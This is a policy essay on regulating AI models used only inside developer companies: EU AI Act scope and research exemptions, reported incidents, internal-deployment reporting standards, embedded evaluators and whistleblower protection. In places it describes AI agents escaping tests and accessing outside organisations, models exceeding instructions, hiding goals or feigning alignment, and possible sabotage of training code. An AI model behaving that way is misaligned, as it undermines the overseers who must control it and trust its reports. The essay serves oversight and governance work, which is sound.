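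Under the Commission's test, a model that only drafts the company's own contracts would probably not count, but a system that analyses European users' private messages probably would, even if no outsider can use it.

Pistillo also considers a broader reading, in which giving a model to staff would itself count as placing it on the market. The EU's regulation on deforestation, for example, treats goods that a trader uses in its own business as part of a commercial activity. But Pistillo concedes that this reading may fail because it would leave little difference between two terms that the Act defines separately.

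A more persuasive argument for covering internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them is that excluding them would conflict with the Act's purpose. The Act would still cover an internal system built on a weaker, specialised model, while developers would have no duties under it for the systems most likely to cause serious harm.

### The two research exemptions

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service specifically for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) may therefore cover a model that does research, and Article 2(8) may cover the work of building and testing any model.

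A developer could argue that automated AI research falls under Article 2(6)'s exemption for scientific research. The exemption covers only AI "specifically" developed for that "sole" purpose, which makes the argument difficult for a general-purpose model, since it usually has other uses. Under Recital 25, other AI systems used in research remain subject to the Act. The recital also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither.

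Pistillo distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research by borrowing from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research aims to develop a product or improve its production. By analogy, a small, isolated experiment on how models deceive people would be scientific, but work to make training more efficient would be product-oriented.

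The comparison has limits. A tonne has no obvious equivalent in AI, and Pistillo acknowledges that some scientific research is done on a huge scale, such as the work at the Large Hadron Collider. Purpose is also hard to judge, because a discovery from basic research may end up in the next product. Developers might prefer a comparison with the EU's data protection law, under which scientific research is interpreted broadly and includes technological development and privately funded work. If a court accepted that comparison, far more corporate research could be exempt, although a model also used for other purposes would still fail the "sole purpose" test.

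The main dispute over Article 2(8) is when its exemption ends. If giving a system to staff in the EU puts it into service, the exemption ends on the first day of internal use. If only supply to outsiders counts, the exemption lasts until the company releases the model, or indefinitely if it never does. Whether the Act applies and how long the exemption lasts therefore both depend on what "own use" means. Staff trials would be especially hard to classify because they are both tests and real work.

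### When the model stays outside the EU

"Own use" counts only if it is "in the Union", and Pistillo says it remains unclear how regulators and courts will interpret those words. An American company with a Dublin office could try to avoid the Act by letting only its staff in California use its agent. The law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025) that all the guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market refer to the EU or European market.

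A regulator could also rely on Article 2(1)(c), which covers systems outside the EU whose output is used inside it. Pistillo gives the example of a company that runs a research system abroad and shares the results with its European staff, who use them. A regulator might go further and argue that training code written in California is "used in the Union" when Europeans use the resulting model. That would be a very broad reading of the words, because customers use the model and never see the code that trained it.

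Even if the output route in Article 2(1)(c) brings a system under the Act, the duties for models may not apply. The article refers only to systems, and Recital 97 applies when a company makes a system available on the market or puts it into service. By definition, putting a system into service for the company's own use means using it in the EU. The Act might therefore cover a system that runs only in California but not the model inside it.

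### What the Code of Practice adds

The 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act binds every company within its scope, including those that haven't signed the Code. Signatories can use the Code as an accepted way to show that they meet their duties, while other companies must show that their own methods are adequate. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to Meta. The duties for models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gave signatories a year to put the Code fully into practice before it would enforce the duties with fines.

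The Code's chapter on safety and security covers a model's whole life, including development before it reaches the market. Signatories agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. They must treat the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of such risks. If a company plans to sell a model in the EU, its duties therefore start well before release, and its assessment has to include months of internal use. It is harder to establish that the Act covers models a company never sells.

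The most detailed report, however, is required only for models placed on the market. Before placing a model there, a signatory must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to Pistillo's quotations from the Code, the report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how the company plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems.

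A regulator could learn a lot about internal deployment from such a report, but it may arrive too late. If internal use counts as placing the model on the market, the company must provide the report before staff start using the model. Otherwise, the report is due only when the company releases the model, and the company never has to write one for a model it only uses internally.

The duty to notify is similarly unclear. A company must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold, which could be before training ends. The Commission's FAQ applies this duty to companies "developing" such a model in one passage, but refers to models "to be placed on the EU market" in another. A company that intends to use its model only internally could rely on the second wording and not notify the Commission.

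### Two models in the same office

Suppose the Dublin office uses two unreleased models. Researchers trained the first to hide a goal, so that they could study whether safety tests would reveal it. The second writes code for training the company's next commercial model.

| Question | Model built to study misalignment | Model writing commercial training code |
|---|---|---|
| Has the company put a system into service in the EU? | Possibly, if researchers use it as part of a system | Yes, on Pistillo's reading |
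| Is scientific research its only purpose? | Yes | No, the research serves a product |
| Is it still only in development or testing? | Not decisive, as the research exemption applies | No, staff rely on its work |
| Is its work essential to a product for others? | No | Probably |
| Likely result | Exempt | Covered, but open to dispute |

Pistillo gives models like the first, which researchers call model organisms, as a leading example of scientific research. The exemption is less certain if the researchers fine-tuned a commercial model to make theirs, because the company did not develop the original specifically for research. Pistillo leaves open whether a research system can be exempt when the model inside it was built for general use. The company could also lose the exemption by using the model for a second purpose, such as testing the monitors for its commercial products.

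For the second model, the hardest question is whether its work is "essential". The company could argue that its engineers could write the training code themselves, but that would be difficult to maintain if AI already writes most of its code. The company could also argue that the next model is not yet a product it provides to anyone. The Commission's guidance doesn't settle this point, and a dispute over automated AI research would probably begin there.

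A company that wants to avoid the dispute can assess the second model before its European staff get access. If it later releases the model, it will need most of that assessment anyway.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation under the US state laws.

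Blocking market access is a weaker threat when the developer doesn't sell the model. Fines and evaluations would matter more, but the Commission can use them only if it knows the model exists. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the evaluation unit has 36 staff. An open letter described in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) warns that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and urges the EU to build the capacity to check them.

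### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in August. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that it had asked leading developers, whom she did not name, about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In a speech on 9 October, she said that the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models, and that one topic was whether the models ran in environments they could not break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

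Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient. According to Uuk, a Commission spokesperson said in November that further questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed.

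Bloomberg then reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or slip to January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not confirmed any plan for formal investigations or announced that either company had broken the law.

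### Whether an escape ends the research exemption

Both incidents happened during tests, so the companies have an obvious defence under Article 2(8). Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). He thought it a stretch to treat an agent's escape from a test as the company putting it into service.

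An unnamed Commission official took the opposing view, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison with laboratories explains why the Commission wants to act, but it is less good at explaining the Commission's legal power to do so. Laboratories have to follow safety rules before anything leaks, whereas the official accepts that the Commission won't enforce the Act during a test. The definitions of "placing on the market" and "putting into service" also depend on a company supplying something, so an effect on the EU market is not enough, and OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face.

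Bloomberg's sources described another argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The argument is stronger for a model that a company later sells in the EU, because the duty to assess its risks extends back into development. It could apply to GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI placed that model on the EU market. It is weaker for the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI never intended to release.

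If the Commission wins on the ground that the agents escaped, it will have a precedent for accidents that reach the outside world. A court would still have to decide whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company and writes the code for its successor.

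## Reporting on internal use and checking the report

Whatever the courts decide about the AI Act, a regulator can only apply it to systems it knows about. An internal system doesn't draw the complaints, outside tests and press coverage that a public product does, so almost everything a regulator knows about it comes from the developer.

Powers to demand documents don't solve this problem. Kwon and Casper describe it as circular. A regulator can't compel a company to hand over information until it has shown that the law covers the company's system, but to show this it needs that information, such as how much computing power went into training the system and what the company uses it for. Officials also have to know what to ask for. They can request the safety tests of a public model by name, but not those of a research agent they have never heard of.

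Regulators of other dangerous industries get information much earlier than AI regulators do. Kwon and Casper point out that US nuclear inspectors work at the plants and have live monitoring data, and that drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins. AI companies mostly send summaries and report certain incidents, as the state laws require. A regulator that hears only about incidents doesn't know what normal use looks like, so it can't easily recognise a worrying change before something goes wrong.

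With a good report on internal use, the regulator knows which systems exist, and therefore what else to ask about. But the laws let companies decide most of what goes into the report. In 2026, two groups of researchers proposed what it should contain.

### Two threats, with means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues designed their standard so that one report would suit the rules of California, New York and the EU. The company makes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its internal use of AI systems is acceptably safe. The argument covers the threat that an AI system might take harmful actions on its own initiative and the threat that an employee or contractor might misuse, steal or sabotage a model. For each threat, the company considers whether the system or person has the means, the motive and the opportunity to cause serious harm.

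| Threat | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving AI | Scores on hard programming and research tasks, and how much of the company's real research the model does | Behaviour when the model seems to be unobserved, cheating in training, and incidents staff have seen | The model's jobs and permissions, and tests of the safeguards around it |
| Insiders | How much more help the internal model gives than public ones, and whether it refuses harmful requests from staff | Background checks and records of security violations | How many people have each level of access, and how the company logs and limits their use |

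Harm requires means, motive and opportunity, so a company could base its case on the absence of any one. The claim that a model lacks the means gets weaker as the model improves, and the claim that it lacks the opportunity depends on safeguards that the company has to keep testing. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, because a very capable model in wide use may have both the means and the opportunity. But motive is hard to measure, since models sometimes only pretend to share their developer's goals. Companies should therefore give evidence on all three, so that the case still holds if one part fails.

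The company has to show that its internal use adds little to the risk from AI that is already public. This is a sensible test for misuse by insiders, but it becomes easier to meet as public models become more dangerous. An internal model that would have looked unacceptable one year could pass the next without any improvement in its safeguards.

A new report is due when a system is riskier than anything the company has released and the previous safety case no longer holds. The company then has 14 days to update it. The company also reports every three months in case many small changes have added up. Greater capability, fewer safeguards or an unusual training method can bring a system within the standard. Adding a single tool normally doesn't, but one tool might let the model change training code, so a company adopting the standard should add "wider permissions" to the list of changes that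 can bring a system within it.

Delaney and colleagues also want each report to include the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and to explain any evidence it leaves out. When METR assessed GPT-5, for example, it said it had skipped some sabotage tests because the model wasn't capable enough for them to be necessary. Without such an explanation, readers can't tell whether an omission was deliberate.

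The standard covers only deliberate harm and leaves out honest failures, such as faulty code from a model whose task was too hard for it. Delaney and colleagues consider these failures important but outside the scope of their guide. A company that follows the guide should report honest failures separately, since they can damage later models too.

### Four kinds of facts

Charnock and colleagues, who define internal deployment by the privileged work a model does, start from a list of questions sorted into four categories.

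| Category | What the company would disclose | Why it might object |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, how they score on AI research tasks, and what share of internal computing they use | Competitors could infer its strategy or learn of a new model early |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work without direction, and how much of their work people review | Competitors could copy its methods, and little human review would look bad |
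| Safety mitigations | Which safeguards apply, how staff have tested them, and how the models do on misalignment tests | Attackers could learn about its defences |
| Governance | Which uses are banned, who has access, and how staff report incidents | Readers might see that its internal rules are weak |

A company that isn't ready to answer everything could begin with the four disclosures that Charnock and colleagues consider most useful for the least burden:

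1. the worrying behaviours it monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
2. how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones
3. the safeguards on its internal models
4. the share of changes to its training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and how they review them.

The share of changes that experts review is especially useful because readers can compare it from one report to the next. If it fell from 60% to 20% in six months, they would know that oversight was falling behind, even if the company described its review process in the same words each time. But the short list leaves out which tasks the models do and how long they work alone. Experts might review most changes to training code while agents wrote the safety tests unsupervised, and readers couldn't tell from the report. A company should add a list of tasks, which has little downside if it stays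 general.

Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting after any significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They prefer a separate periodic report to a section in a model's system card, because system cards are published with releases and may not cover work unrelated to the released model. They want companies to report new privileged uses even if the existing safety case covers them. Most of the effort will probably come at the start, when the company has to make an inventory of its internal models, which should be difficult only if it doesn't already know what it is running.

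The two proposals work best together because readers need the facts to check the argument, and without the argument they would have to decide for themselves whether the risk was acceptable.

### One entry written twice

Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to help write the code that trains its other models. A vague entry in its report might read:

> We use an advanced internal model to support our research. We have appropriate safeguards in place, and our experts review important changes. We consider the risk low.

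It would be hard to prove any of this false. The company decides what is "appropriate" and which changes are "important", and the entry would be equally true if experts read one change in a thousand. Here is a version that an outsider could check:

> Since 2 March, agents running our unreleased Model K have written changes to our training code, working for up to six hours without human direction. In April they proposed 12,400 changes. Engineers read 3,100 of these (25%) before they took effect, including every change to code for large training runs. Another AI model read the rest. K completes 61% of our internal research tasks, compared with 44% for our best public model. In April staff recorded nine cases in which K exceeded its instructions, and the confidential annex describes each one. We consider the risk of serious sabotage low, mainly because engineers read the most important changes.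 The best argument against this is that engineers found only 14 of the 20 faults we planted in a test. We will repeat the test in July, and will stop K from changing training code if they find fewer than 14.

A regulator that reads this learns that Model K exists and can ask for the records of the nine incidents or of the test. An evaluator with access to the company's systems could count the changes. One unread change to a large training run would disprove the company's main safety claim.

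Readers can also disagree with the company's reasoning. Twenty planted faults are too few for a precise result, because finding 14 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%. If the true rate is 70% and does not change, the engineers still have about a 39% chance of finding fewer than 14 in July. A critic could fairly tell the company to plant more faults, which is more specific advice than anyone could have given about the vague entry.

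The better entry could still mislead, because the company might have left out another model that does riskier work, or counted a change as "read" when an engineer only glanced at it. The test of planted faults helps with the second problem, but only someone inside the company can look for models missing from the report.

### The risks of telling too much

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything in an entry like this. The 12,400 changes would give competitors an idea of how much research the company has automated. Details of its safeguards could help an attacker or a malicious employee, and Delaney and colleagues add that misbehaving AI systems might read them too. Charnock and colleagues also worry that if a company revealed it was moving much more computing power to internal research, its competitors might feel they had to move more of theirs.

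The proposed remedy is to publish a summary and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators in confidence. The company in the example could publish that engineers read about a quarter of the changes, without giving the total number of changes. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company could also tell regulators how its internal models relate to its public ones, and publish this after a short delay. Delaney and colleagues would put everything about insiders in a confidential annex, just as companies usually keep the results of security tests private.

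This works well for security, because the public doesn't need to know exactly how a safeguard works if somebody independent can confirm that it does. It works less well for the pace of research, because the figure the public most needs may also be the one that would help competitors.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall speedup above two plausible. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

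The public wording was defensible, but it hid how close Anthropic thought it was to the doubling named in its own policy. Outsiders know this because METR had read both the public and confidential versions and was free to discuss the difference. Confidential detail protects the public only if someone who has read it can tell them whether the public summary is fair.

A regulator could check a company's report, but it would need secure facilities and staff who understand the material. Kwon and Casper note that governments have set up such arrangements for banks, nuclear plants and drug companies. Until they do the same for AI, officials have little choice but to accept a company's account without checking it.

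Confidentiality can also make companies more willing to look for problems. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may avoid looking if it would have to publish what it finds. A confidential review reduces this temptation but doesn't remove it, because a regulator may still act on what it learns. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written report could later be used against them. This risk deters a company only if someone eventually finds out that the report was misleading.

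### How an outsider can judge a report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers an earlier Anthropic report. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text and other materials, which let METR assess whether the information was adequate and the analysis rigorous, and describe what Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places.

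Readers with only the public version can still check whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether the company has explained what it left out. They can also compare reports over time. If three reports include the share of changes that people review and the fourth omits it, readers have reason to ask why.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building outside evaluations around the developer's own safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. This makes good use of a small team's time, but the developer chooses its claims, so evaluators who test only those may never look at an internal use it failed to mention. Evaluators also need enough freedom to look for unmentioned uses.

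### METR's assessment of four companies

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR tried a broader approach than reviewing what one company had written, assessing the agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to each company's most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company which non-public information could be published, and then wrote the public report.

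METR thought that internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but that these would not have been highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop them. It expected this to change within months as models improved.

The assessment covered whole companies instead of single models, and METR designed it to be repeatable regardless of model releases. This suits internal deployment much better than a test at launch. METR also had enough access to put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. But it published the findings on 19 May, two months after the assessment ended, when some of the companies were probably already using newer models.

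The companies could not veto the public report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. If companies with worse results were more likely to withdraw, the published findings would make the industry look safer than it was.

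Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted these changes only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It gave the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after their comments. It avoided inviting comparisons between them, and in some cases dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

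METR said that its work depends on good relationships with the companies and that this had influenced both the project's design and its smaller decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. Its openness about these compromises makes the report more credible, but one reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. METR can't do the work without access, and a company that dislikes one assessment can decline the next.

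### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 several leading AI companies committed to letting outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. This could help with the problem of not knowing what to ask for, because an evaluator who talks to engineers every day may hear about a new agent long before it appears in a report.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who could watch models in training, follow the decisions about them and speak directly to staff. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them.

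On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-level access. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot block METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

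These terms seem narrower than those for METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, which came out three weeks later. For that study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which let it withhold most of the key evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. If Anthropic interprets the new categories narrowly, later reports should give readers much more to check.

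OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four evaluators, each with an agreed subject: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or control across training, testing and internal deployment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

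OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to run the pilot. He thought it plausibly met OpenAI's commitments under a White House accord, but not Altman's pledge, and hoped it would lead to something fuller.

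| | METR's four-company pilot | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal models and information the companies supplied | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed subject |
| Can the company block publication? | No, but it could withdraw silently | No | No, but it can ask for a delay |
| What it can redact | Any non-public information about itself | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information |
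| What evaluators can say about the limits | METR noted redactions it considered highly relevant | METR can comment on each redaction | Apollo Research can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is stronger than OpenAI's programme on access and redaction. But Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish, so the comparison would be closer if it included them. OpenAI's programme uses four organisations with different expertise, so if one misses a problem or becomes too close to the company, another may notice.

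The most important difference between the evaluators is what they can find by accident. Apollo Research's work covers internal deployment, so it could discover a great deal about how OpenAI's models behave when used inside the company. Transluce could show that an internal test is poor, but its work wouldn't lead it to an unreported agent in another department. Researchers with employee-level access can follow unexpected leads, though six people will still miss much of what happens in a large company.

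Independence is harder to judge than access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR, a non-profit supported by donors, seems to meet that standard. Accenture is a harder case because it earns money by helping businesses use AI, and Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. OpenAI's rules for its evaluators include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, which are useful because an evaluator who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to be lenient.

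Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of the bank examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The daily work is similar, but bank examiners have legal powers and don't need the bank's consent, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. A law that required companies to accept evaluators, and protected them from dismissal over unwelcome findings, would make the two arrangements more alike. Apollo Research adds that embedded evaluation may achieve little unless its findings affect the company's decisions.

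### Whistleblowers

Employees can disclose what a company leaves out of its reports and doesn't show its evaluators. Kwon and Casper consider protecting these employees essential because insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations.

California's law protects employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on its response. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in New York's law.

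The protection covers a narrow group of employees, but the problem could come up anywhere in the company. An engineer who notices that an agent has begun choosing training data may have no formal responsibility for risk, and so may not qualify. Even employees who do qualify have to recognise that something is wrong, realise that it matters legally and accept that speaking up may harm their careers. An internal channel is also of limited use when the concern is about the company's executives.

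Companies could go beyond what the law requires by protecting everyone who uses or builds an internal system, including contractors, and letting them speak to embedded evaluators without a manager's approval. An employee who wouldn't go to a regulator or a journalist might mention a worry to an evaluator who works alongside them.
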